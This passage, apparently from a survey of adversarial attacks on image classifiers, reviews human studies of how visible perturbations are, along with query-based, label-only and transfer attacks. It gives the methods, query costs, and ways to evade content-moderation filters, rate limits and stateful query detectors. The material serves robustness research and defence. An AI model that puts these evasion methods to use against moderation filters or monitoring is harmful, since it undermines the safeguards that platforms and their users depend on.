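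*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports the clearest test at the usual budgets. In it, 330 people recruited online each viewed 50 images of birds, at 224 × 224 pixels, and judged whether each image had been altered. The images were ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four attacked at different ℓ∞ budgets. Beforehand, participants saw a clean image next to a heavily attacked one, and another clean image next to a barely attacked one.

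The table sets their detection rates beside the accuracy of two versions of ResNet-50 on the same kind of photograph, under AutoAttack.

| Budget ε (ℓ∞) | How often people spotted the attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 73.72% | 34.63% |
| 1/255 | Rarely | 0.15% | 27.79% |
| 2/255 | Rarely | 0.00% | 22.19% |
| 4/255 | More than half the time | 0.00% | 13.37% |
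| 8/255 | Over 80% of the time | 0.00% | 4.59% |

An attacker with full access to the ordinary network has no reason to use changes larger than 1/255, which people are bad at spotting. This fits Carlini and Wagner's results on ImageNet, in which the smallest perturbations that produced any wrong label averaged about 1/255. The adversarially trained network keeps about four-fifths of its clean accuracy at 1/255, so an attacker who wants to defeat it reliably has to use changes large enough for most people to spot. This is a benefit of adversarial training, although here the training reduced the network's accuracy on clean photographs by more than half.

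People who weren't expecting altered images would probably do worse than these volunteers, who knew that some images were altered and had seen examples. Each photograph also appeared in five versions, so the volunteers could compare them from memory. Someone who answered "altered" for all 50 images would have caught all 40 attacks. The poor results at the two lowest budgets suggest that few people did this, but a detection rate always needs checking against the false alarms on clean images.

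People sometimes report damage that isn't there. *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) studied attacks on software that detects forged faces. In the study, 775 people compared pairs of images and rated the loss of quality on a five-point scale, where 5 meant the least loss. Pairs of identical images scored 4.49 on average. Pairs in which one image had a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to many images, scored about the same. Without the identical pairs as a baseline, a score of around 4.5 would have looked like evidence of slight but visible damage.

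Results also depend on the wording of the answers participants can choose from. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), a study of models that locate people's limbs, 36 participants rated 31 pairs of original and attacked images. A rating of 1 meant no visible difference, 2 a visible but not annoying difference, and 3 an annoying one. The average stayed below 2 at budgets up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255. An average just under 2 could mean that nearly everyone saw the difference and nobody minded it, so these ratings do not contradict the bird experiment. They suggest that people may tolerate changes they can see.

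### Flat areas, viewing time and the original

Göpfert and colleagues tested how much the location of the noise affects how visible it is. They attacked 80 ImageNet photographs in two ways. The basic attack takes repeated gradient sign steps over the whole image. The adapted attack measures how much the grey levels vary around each pixel and confines the changes to areas of fine detail. Both attacks continued until the model gave a chosen wrong label with 99% confidence, which takes a larger change than just causing a misclassification.

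Each of the 35 participants saw 240 pairs of images for five seconds per pair and answered "identical" or "different". One third of the pairs showed the original image beside itself, one third beside a version altered by the basic attack, and the rest beside a version altered by the adapted attack. Participants nearly always recognised identical pairs. They called images altered by the basic attack identical to the originals less than half the time, and those altered by the adapted attack more than half the time.

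Hiding the noise in detailed areas clearly works, though not as well as the paper claims. The paper describes the adapted attack as imperceptible even to an astute observer, but its own statistical test found that people called an original image and its altered version identical significantly less often than they did two images that really were identical. Some artefacts remained around sharp edges. Restricting the attack to fewer pixels also makes it harder, because each pixel has to change more. In one demonstration with random masks, the attack needed 14 rounds when the masks allowed an average of 43% of full strength across the image, and 86 rounds when they allowed 4%.

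Handwritten digits have a nearly uniform background, so added noise is easy to see. The perturbation limit (ε) of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used for digits can brighten black pixels by 76 steps out of 255, which leaves obvious grey speckle. Digit experiments with limits this large provide little evidence about invisible attacks.

People can miss an attack even when they have plenty of time to compare the image with the original. *SSTA* (2023) allowed 100 seconds for each image, with the clean original on the left, and its 20 or so participants still generally judged the attacked versions to be the same. That attack shifts parts of the picture slightly instead of adding noise, so comparing this result with the five-second experiment does not isolate the effect of time. Practice may help more than a longer look. Göpfert and colleagues remark that anyone who looks at a number of attacked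 images soon learns to recognise typical patterns, which differ from one network to another.

Viewers who don't have the original are generally easier to fool, because grain or a slight colour cast could also come from a cheap camera or heavy compression. A small copy on a phone may hide fine grain, but enlarging a tiny image to fill a screen turns each altered pixel into a visible block. The bird experiment used photographs about seven times as wide as a CIFAR-10 image, so its detection rates may not apply to the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10.

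### A few strongly changed pixels

An attacker can change a few pixels a lot instead of changing every pixel slightly. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits by turning selected pixels fully white. They got the label they wanted in 97.10% of attempts, and successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels in each image.

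Online participants, 349 in all, judged whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. They named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They named 90% correctly when the attack had changed fewer than 112 pixels (14.29% of the image), and 71% when it had changed more.

Papernot and colleagues took this to mean that people cannot perceive the perturbation. The experiment doesn't support that, because nobody asked the participants whether the images looked altered. White specks on a black background are easy to see, even when the digit is still readable. The experiment does show that people could usually still recognize the digit, though often not when more than 112 pixels were changed. A version of the attack that darkened pixels instead of brightening them seemed harder to see, but in a smaller test it produced the chosen label only 64.7% of the time.

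The extreme case is the one-pixel attack, which dates from 2017. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies of it. The attacker usually finds the pixel by differential evolution, a search that starts with many guesses at a position and colour, combines the better ones and repeats. According to the review, such an attack can mislead a classifier without perceptibly changing the image.

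The visibility of a one-pixel change depends mostly on the size of the image and on what surrounds the pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and a 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176. Turning one CIFAR-10 pixel from black to white gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.73, and moving every value in the image by 8/255 gives 1.74. Despite the similar distances, the first change is a bright dot that stands out on a dark background and the second is a faint grain. The same dot could easily go unseen in a large, busy photograph, but Morshed and colleagues find that models are most vulnerable when images are small, because each pixel then carries more of the content. Göpfert and colleagues find that one-pixel attacks work only for some images and some target labels.

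People see an adversarial patch at once, and the attacker relies on their taking it for a sticker or an advertisement.

### Changes meant to look natural

Some attacks set no limit on how much they change pixels and aim for a result that could pass as an ordinary picture. They may recolour a wall or use an image generator to redraw part of the scene. Fazlija and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether such attacks fool people, in which 346 participants gave more than 34,000 ratings of real and attacked ImageNet pictures. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

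A later study built on the prototype design in *How Real Is Real?* (2024). Participants first take a colour-blindness test, since anyone who fails it would probably miss many of the changes, and then show that they understand the task. They rate how modified each image looks, and an attack counts as imperceptible if the average rating for its images is within 0.2 of the average for real images. The real images are other pictures from the same collection, because old, low-resolution ImageNet photographs can look odd even when unmodified.

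All six attacks failed the test. The test compares averages, so people may have missed some images, but the result still undermines earlier claims of imperceptibility that rested on automated measures or small viewer studies. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from 2024, also consistently flagged images altered by four of the six attacks, so even an old model could do a first screening.

*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters an image's background and tries to leave the main subject unchanged. It adds a less prominent object there, which absorbs part of the change that would otherwise distort the subject. With full access to the model, two of the paper's three methods made it assign the attacker's chosen label at least 95% of the time. For each of 5,400 images, three people picked the main subject from four labels, which included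 the true subject and the attacker's target. The majority chose the true subject for 5,398 images.

Like the digit experiment, this measures whether people recognise the content, and the annotators did not have to say whether the image looked altered. One version of the attack is also harder to interpret because the added object belongs to the target class. If the target is "school bus" and the attack adds a school bus behind a dog, the model's label describes something in the picture, though not its main subject. That error is less surprising than labelling a picture "school bus" when it contains no bus. Whiting out the added object removed the target label in 597 of 1,130 successful attacks by one of the methods, so the model was often relying on that object.

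Changes to an image can also be disguised as weather. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that blends simulated fog into aerial and satellite photographs and uses the model's gradients to adjust the fog's pattern. With full access to the model, the attack caused misclassification in an average of 96.79% of cases on one image collection and 99.96% on another. Most models kept over 90% of their normal accuracy in unadjusted fog of the same density, so the fog's pattern mattered much more than the loss of visibility.

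The attacked image is 60% fog and 40% original, so a pixel's value can change by up to 153 of the 255 steps, about 19 times the 8/255 budget. Anyone would see the fog, but they may not find it suspicious. Zhuang and colleagues describe it as visually natural, but they support this with example images, not a test on viewers. An analyst who knew that the sky was clear that day might well object. The results of Fazlija and colleagues are a reason not to accept such descriptions without evidence.

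### When an attacker needs the change to be invisible

Visible changes are a problem for an attacker only if someone who might object sees the image in time to act and would treat the changes as a reason to do so. Someone pirating a boxing match or a thief with a stolen phone doesn't have this problem. Neither does someone who posts a photograph of banned goods for sale, since the buyers only need to recognise the product.

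In other cases the image only has to look genuine. A forged face, for example, has to fool both detection software and human viewers. The viewers never see the unperturbed forgery, so the perturbation can be visible as long as it looks like ordinary compression artifacts. A strange pattern on a smooth cheek would be more likely to make them suspicious.

Attacks most need to be hard to see where trained staff look at the same images as the model. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* argues that faint attacks are more dangerous in such systems, because even an untrained operator can usually see what went wrong at a perturbation size of 8/255. This assumes that the operator looks at every image, not just the model's labels or the cases it has flagged.

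## Attacks that see only the model's answers

In a query attack, the attacker uses the model's answers instead of its gradient. The number of images the attacker must send depends mostly on how much each answer reveals and whether the attack is targeted.

### What each kind of answer reveals

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives a photograph of a cat a score of 0.62 for "cat" and 0.0003 for "bus". The attacker changes the image faintly, and the scores become 0.61 and 0.0004. If the service returns all 1,000 scores, the attacker learns that the change helped, whether the aim is to stop the classifier from answering "cat" or to make it answer "bus". If the service returns only the top label and its score, the attacker sees "cat" fall by 0.01 but learns nothing about "bus". If it returns only the top label, the attacker sees "cat" both times and cannot tell that the scores changed.

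Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) formally rank these kinds of access in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*. One kind ranks above another if an attacker could use its answers to compute the other's. Anyone with the model's parameters can compute the scores, and anyone with the scores can pick out the top label, but neither step works in reverse. Since an attacker can always ignore extra information, the best possible attack that uses scores should never do worse than the best possible attack that uses labels. Among the attacks researchers have built, however, those that use more access sometimes do worse than those that use less.

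*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared the three kinds of access, all of which existed in real products at the time. A commercial nudity detector returned a probability, Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for a few top labels, and Google Photos attached tags with no scores.

### Estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

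The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to move one pixel value up and then down and see how the score changes. The network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, so a single gradient would cost 536,406 queries. Natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising without gradients, is much cheaper because it changes every pixel at once. The attacker draws a pattern of random noise, u, and sends two images, one with the pattern added and one with it subtracted. After m such pairs, the estimate is

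ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

F is the score of the label the attacker wants, and σ sets the strength of the noise. A pattern that raises the score when added and lowers it when subtracted has a positive weight in the sum, and one that doesn't change the score has a weight of zero. With σ = 0.001, for example, scores of 0.0312 and 0.0308 give a weight of 0.0004 / 0.002 = 0.2. The attacker then takes a PGD step, using the estimate in place of the true gradient, and repeats the process with new noise.

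The estimate from 50 pairs is poor: it is only about seven times (√50) as well aligned with the true gradient as a single random pattern would be, and is still nearly at right angles to the gradient. The attack works anyway because, over many steps, the random errors largely cancel while the small correct parts add up.

Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on Inception v3, with a randomly chosen target label for each image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. They used 1,000 images, but only 100 for the label-only attack.

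| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | about 2,700,000 |

The budget is nearly 13 steps out of 255, well above the eight that people usually spotted in the bird experiment, so anyone looking for alterations in these images would probably notice them.

When the model returns only its top label and score, the attacker can see the target's score only while the target is the top label. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target class and gradually blends in the original image, raising the target's score whenever the target is about to lose first place. When the model returns only a label, the attack creates a substitute score by adding slight noise to 50 copies of the image and counting how many still receive the target label. Fifty times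 49,624 queries is about 2.5 million, so computing the substitute score accounts for nearly all of the extra queries.

### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradient. It still needs the model's scores, but only to decide whether a random change was an improvement.

Square Attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the maximum allowed change. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, makes the whole square differ from the original image by plus or minus that same amount. It keeps the square only if this shrinks the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest score. On a 224 × 224 image, the squares start at about 50 pixels wide and get smaller as the search goes on.

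In the main test the attack could use up to 10,000 queries on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Any wrong label counted as a success. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Network | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of one query on VGG-16 means that the opening stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images. The attack did worse with an ℓ2 budget of 5, failing on 0.7% to 7.1% of images and averaging 377 to 1,100 queries.

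The shape of the changes strongly affects how many queries an attack needs. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels on ResNet-50 but scattered them at random, each with its own sign, the mean number of queries rose from 73 to 401. They attribute this to the filters in such networks, which process small square neighbourhoods and so respond more strongly to a uniform block than to scattered pixels.

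The NES attack had to reach one specific label out of 1,000, while the Square Attack, which uses random search, could stop at any of the other 999. Their query counts, 11,550 and 197, therefore don't show that random search is nearly 60 times as efficient as NES.

Random search also works where gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues took the digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes and attacked it with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. PGD, with full access to the model and 100 restarts, reduced its accuracy to 36.0%, while the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4% using only the model's scores. Athalye and colleagues included a black-box attack beating a white-box one among their warning signs of a flawed evaluation, and AutoAttack includes the Square Attack partly to catch such cases.

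### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

Most small changes to an image well inside one class leave its label the same, so an attacker who sees only the label learns little from each query. At the boundary between two labels, roughly half of all small changes flip the label, so each query gives the attacker about one bit of information.

The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts from an image that the model already gives a label the attacker wants, such as pure noise or, in a targeted attack, any photograph of the target class. It takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image, and then a small step towards the original. If the model still gives a label the attacker wants, the attack keeps the new position. It also adjusts the size of the sideways step so that about half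 of the attempts succeed, as expected if the boundary were nearly flat at that scale. Repeating these steps brings the image very close to the original.

Given enough queries, the attack can find perturbations about as small as those found by attacks with full access to the model. On ResNet-50, the median squared ℓ2 size of its perturbations was less than half that of the Carlini and Wagner attack and about a third larger than that of DeepFool, also a gradient method. However, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) report in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the original attack needs over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably.

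HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, gets more out of the same kind of answer. Each round has three steps:

1. The attack halves the interval between the original and a misclassified image again and again until it lands on the boundary.
2. It adds many small random patterns rᵢ to the image there and records zᵢ = +1 if the model misclassifies the result and −1 if it does not. The average, (1/n) Σ zᵢrᵢ, is an estimate of the direction that leads away from the correct label.
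3. It takes a large step in that direction, halving the step until the image is still misclassified, and returns to the first step.

This is similar to NES, but uses a plus or minus sign where NES uses the difference between two scores. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, 93% of the attack's queries under the ℓ2 norm were for single yes-or-no checks, mostly in the second step.

The table gives their counts for several label-only attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, in which any wrong label was a success. The right-hand column shows how many queries still returned the correct label.

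| Attack | Median size reached | Total queries | Queries with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

An ℓ2 size of 10 is six or seven steps out of 255 per value, much larger than the perturbations Brendel and colleagues sought. Like the Square Attack, RayS flips the sign of the change inside rectangular blocks, but it tests whether each flip brings the boundary closer. *ADBA* (2024) compares candidate directions using an approximate distance to the boundary. On six ImageNet models, it reports clearly better results than four leading label-only attacks.

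RayS needed 328 queries and the label-only version of NES needed 2.7 million, even though RayS had a stricter limit on how much it could change the image. Better methods account for part of the gap, and much of the rest is because RayS could count any wrong label as a success.

### The settings researchers have neglected

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, sorted 164 black-box attacks by what each one assumes about the attacker. ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a kind of review that tries to put a field in order.) They used four questions:

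- Can the attacker query the model before submitting the final image?
- If so, does the model return a label, the top few scores or all of them?
- How closely does the attacker's own data match the model's training data: not at all, partly or completely?
- Does the attacker have enough of that data to train a useful model?

Together the answers define 24 settings, 12 of which are empty in Suya and colleagues' table. Most of the research covers the extremes, where the attacker either has almost no data and relies on queries alone, or has data or a ready-made model that very closely matches the target's training data.

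In most of the unexplored settings, the attacker's data matches the model's training data only in part or not at all. Suya and colleagues think the most realistic case is an attacker with plenty of roughly similar data. Someone attacking a hospital's image classifier can download millions of ordinary photographs but is unlikely to have that hospital's scans.

The other gap is in attacks on services that return only their top few scores. Commercial services commonly do this, yet Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for it, the NES variant described above. They adapted the Square Attack to this setting and tested it on targeted attacks with only the top label's score visible and a limit of 100,000 queries. The adapted version clearly beat the NES variant as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, which uses only labels, beat the adapted version over most of the query range.

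This is because the attacker can see the target class's score only while that class ranks first. The attack therefore cannot start from the original image. It must start from a picture of the target class and move towards the original, as a label-only attack does. The score then measures how safely the target class ranks first, while the attacker's problem is that the image is still too far from the original. The adapted attack has to decide how much of that score to give up for each reduction in distance. A fixed rule for this failed, so Suya and colleagues had to design one that loosened after ten unsuccessful attempts in a row.

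This is a failure of method and doesn't show that the top score is worthless, since an attacker who has the score could ignore it and run SignFlip. There are also signs that the score helps. At a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that used all the scores nearly always succeeded. Suya and colleagues cite a success rate of just over 30% for their own attack in the same discussion. A company that reveals only the top score makes the known attacks much weaker, but it is relying partly on few people having tried to build better ones.

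They also found that some published comparisons put the older attack at a disadvantage. One paper let its new method use surrogate models but compared it with a Square Attack that had none. When the Square Attack could use them too, its average fell from 2,317 queries to 117, compared with 1,242 for the new method.

### What 20,000 queries cost

If an NES attack uses 100 queries (50 pairs) per step and takes 200 steps, it needs 20,000 queries for one image. The attacker must start over for each new image.

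The table applies a price and a rate limit, taken from different services, to this example and to the measured counts above. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues quoted a price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for a commercial nudity detector, ignoring a small initial allowance. In 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues recorded X's rate limit as 2,400 posts a day.

| Attack on one image | Queries | Price | Days at 2,400 a day |
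|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, any wrong label (ResNet-50 mean) | 73 | $0.18 | 0.03 |
| NES, chosen label, all scores (median) | 11,550 | $28 | 4.8 |
| Worked example | 20,000 | $48 | 8.3 |
| NES, chosen label, top score (median) | 49,624 | $119 | 21 |
| NES, chosen label, label only (median) | 2,700,000 | $6,480 | 1,125 |

A cost of $48 is no obstacle to attacking a single valuable image, but it is for a spammer with 1,000 images, who would pay $48,000. The rate limit is a bigger obstacle, though using ten accounts would cut the time from eight days to one.

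Account bans are a major obstacle to attacks that need many queries. Under the Meta policy that Debenedetti and colleagues cite, an account cannot post for a day after seven violations, or for 30 days after ten. Score-based attacks such as NES start from the prohibited image itself, so the filter would reject nearly every query until the attack succeeded. At seven rejections per account, 20,000 queries would use up about 2,860 accounts. An attack on a filter with only two outputs would probably need far fewer queries, but even a few hundred rejections would look suspicious.

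Query counts don't include the attacker's computing time. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the earlier answers to choose each new query. The Bayesian attack did better when queries were scarce, but RayS succeeded far more often in the same running time.

### Counting only the queries a filter flags

If rejected images cost more than accepted ones, the total number of queries is the wrong thing to count. Debenedetti and colleagues propose

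cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_flagged is the number of queries that the filter classifies as prohibited, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a rejection. Facebook let users upload 1,000 photographs to one album but restricted them after seven violations. From figures like these, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. They call this an educated guess, because platforms say little about how their filters work.

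The existing attacks look much less practical by this measure. For the label-only attacks in the table above, at least half of all queries returned the label the attacker wanted to escape. A real platform would reject the image each time this happened.

An attacker can reduce the share of queries that are flagged, but only by making more unflagged ones. Repeated halving takes about ten queries to find the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between two images, and the filter flags about half of those queries. Approaching in tiny steps from the permitted side takes up to 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking, using only one egg.

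The trade-off varies by attack. At an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, their modified RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, depending on the task. That was less than half as many as the original RayS needed, but the modified version made two to three and a half times as many queries in total. On a commercial nudity detector, the modification cut the median number of flagged queries from 172 to 79. By their calculation, an attacker would then need 12 accounts instead of 25 under a policy like Meta's.

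The trade-off is poor for HopSkipJump. On ImageNet, the modified version cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.56, from 953 to about 611, but multiplied unflagged ones by 1,419, to more than a million. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, the modified attack costs nearly twice as much as the original. If a flagged query costs 10,000 times as much, the modified attack costs about a quarter less. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that ℓ2 attacks of this kind may not be worth mounting against a real security system.

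### Detecting runs of similar queries

An operator can detect the attacks in this section without waiting for rejections, because they all send hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images, which hardly any ordinary customer does. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner, describes a defence that examines a user's sequence of queries rather than each image alone. Li and colleagues followed in 2022 with Blacklight, a similar detector designed to work at larger scale.

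Chen, Carlini and Wagner report that their defence stopped the existing black-box attacks, and then they attacked it themselves. They used query blinding, in which an attacker who knows about the detector disguises each query so that neighbouring queries look less alike. They tested this with NES, the Boundary Attack and hybrids that also use a surrogate model. In the NES tests, they ran each setting 100 times and allowed up to five million queries for a randomly chosen target label at ε = 0.05. That limit is over 400 times the median number of queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed without a detector.

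Disguising the queries need not spoil the gradient estimate. NES worked better when the random changes were shifts in brightness or in the scale of the pixel values than when they were its usual noise. The disguised queries did not necessarily escape detection, because a detector may still recognise that a brightened copy came from the original. But a defender cannot count on the attack failing as soon as its queries spread out.

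The two kinds of monitoring probably work better together. Debenedetti and colleagues' modified attacks avoid rejections by sending long runs of permitted images that differ by tiny steps, which is the pattern a sequence detector is designed to detect. They did not test the attacks against such a detector. An attacker facing both kinds of monitoring would have to keep rejections low and also make the permitted queries less similar to each other.

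A sequence detector requires the operator to store some record of past images and compare every new one with it. If the comparison covers only one account at a time, an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. If it covers all accounts, it will also flag a popular picture that thousands of people post on the same day.

### How an operator would respond

Nearly all of these experiments ran against a fixed model that answered every query immediately, with no operator watching. They measure how many answers an attack needs, but not whether an operator would let it get that many. An operator who saw 172 rejected versions of one nude photograph could suspend the account, slow its uploads, add the picture to a list of known images or pass the series to a moderator. Any of these responses might end the attack well before it reached the count in the table, and no laboratory test includes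 them. The commercial services that researchers have attacked are a poor substitute, because they sell classification to customers, expect to receive prohibited images and did not appear to monitor queries for them.

Answers from a real service may also be slower and less clear than in the laboratory. A platform may take hours to remove a picture, and the poster may not know whether software or a moderator made the decision. Real services also take ordinary image files, in which each value is one of 256 whole steps. The noise in the NES experiments had a typical size of about a quarter of a step, so saving the image in such a file would erase most of it. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that this rounding made the commercial detector harder to evade than their own models. The perturbations they needed to evade it had a median size of 32/255, and they describe them as noticeable.

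Sometimes no operator sees the attacker's queries. A thief with a stolen phone can try its face recognition as often as the phone allows, and some companies ship encrypted models that run on the customer's own hardware. If an attack on such a model takes 20,000 queries, the attacker only needs time to run them.

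## Transfer from one model to another

In a transfer attack, the attacker may send the target only the finished image. Rate limits then don't slow the attack, and sequence detectors have no series of similar images to detect, but the attacker gets no feedback from the target while making the image. Success depends on how closely the surrogate model resembles the target and on whether the perturbation exploits something the two models have in common.

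### How a transfer attack works

The attacker first chooses a surrogate, either a published model or one they train on images like those the target classifies. They then use a white-box method such as PGD to compute a perturbation that makes the surrogate misclassify an image.

An attack that only optimizes the perturbation against a surrogate model often fails on another model, because the perturbation can fit the surrogate too closely. This resembles overfitting in training, where a network learns quirks of its training images and does badly on new ones. Similarly, the perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate's parameters that another network doesn't share. Suya and colleagues group the published remedies by the part of the attack they change.

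An ensemble attack uses several surrogates instead of one, so a perturbation that fools them all cannot depend on a quirk of just one. With momentum, each step follows a running average of the current and earlier gradients, so a direction that appears at only one point on the path has little influence. With varied inputs, the attacker computes the gradient on resized, shifted or otherwise altered copies of the image, much as developers vary training images to help a model cope with new ones. An attack that uses a feature-level loss tries to disrupt the responses in the surrogate's middle layers instead of its final scores, on the theory that different networks respond to similar things there.

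The attacker then submits one image. If several candidates all fool the surrogate, the attacker can't tell from that alone which to submit, and Suya and colleagues call for better ways to choose. They also criticise the usual practice of comparing transfer attacks over the same number of steps. When they gave each attack the same running time instead, some completed more steps and succeeded more often. Equal running time is the fairer test because someone preparing an image offline is limited by time, if by anything, rather than by the number of steps.

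### Boundaries that line up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed transfer to near-linear behaviour, which is also how it explained adversarial images in general. If two networks learn similar weights, a perturbation that lines up with one set also lines up with the other. The evidence came from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) examined five larger networks trained on ImageNet and found that the networks' gradients were at right angles to one another, but their decision boundaries lined up well.

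The two findings can be reconciled. In an image with 150,528 values, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/388, or 0.003. Two gradients with a cosine of 0.1 are nearly at right angles, 84 degrees apart, but a step along one still moves the other model's score about 39 times as far as a random step of the same size would. If both models were linear, a transferred perturbation would have to be ten times as large as one computed on the target to have the same effect.

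On ImageNet, perturbations with a root mean square size below 2 steps out of 255 fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly, so Liu and colleagues raised the size to about 23. They could make every adversarial image computed on VGG-16 fool ResNet-152 too by moving far enough along a single gradient, but the hardest image needed a change of about 81 steps, nearly a third of the range from black to white.

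### Predictive features that people do not use

The networks have aligned decision boundaries even though nobody trained them to agree about altered images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks agree because they learned the same patterns in the data, including patterns that people cannot see.

A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

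E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose the first average is 0.8 for an animal's outline and 0.3 for a faint texture in its fur. If an attacker can lower the outline's average by only 0.1, it stays at 0.7 and the outline still points to the right class. If the attacker can lower the texture's by 0.5, it falls to −0.2 and the texture points to the wrong class, which makes it a non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features because both improve accuracy on clean images. Two networks trained on similar images are likely to pick up similar textures, so a perturbation that reverses such a texture will mislead both networks.

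#### Training on mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether these features carry information by building a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person. For each image, they chose a different class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and gave the image that class as its label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. It could not have learned this from the visible content, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

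In one version, the researchers chose each image's new class at random, so the visible content predicted almost nothing about the class. In another, they followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a "cat". The second version is the harder test, because a network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and would then get real dogs wrong.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features instead. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. The adjusted image kept mainly the features that the robust network used. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks, had some resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary network to adjust the images, the new network was accurate on clean images but had almost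 no resistance. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture, so it is unlikely that the images had merely encoded the first network's parameters.

#### Objections to the account

The mislabelled images show only that some perturbations contain useful features. Nakkiran constructed adversarial images from which a new network cannot learn anything that helps it classify ordinary images, a counterexample that Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from images that exploit non-robust features.

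This objection is weaker against the feature account as an explanation of transfer. A shared pattern in the data gives a reason to expect an attack on one network to work on another, while a bug in one network's decision boundary gives no particular reason to expect this. The feature account may therefore describe adversarial images that transfer better than those that don't.

The formal definition is also broader than the intended idea, because it would count a combination of a robust feature and a useless fragile one as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but argue that their experiments rule out such combinations as the explanation, since a network trained on them would not have worked on ordinary images.

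### Recognisable shapes in the perturbations

Some of what transfers may be easier for people to recognise than the feature account implies. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that perturbations contain recognisable shapes obscured by noise, and that each network captures only part of a shape. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they used 270 networks to attack ten slightly noisy copies per network, then averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations.

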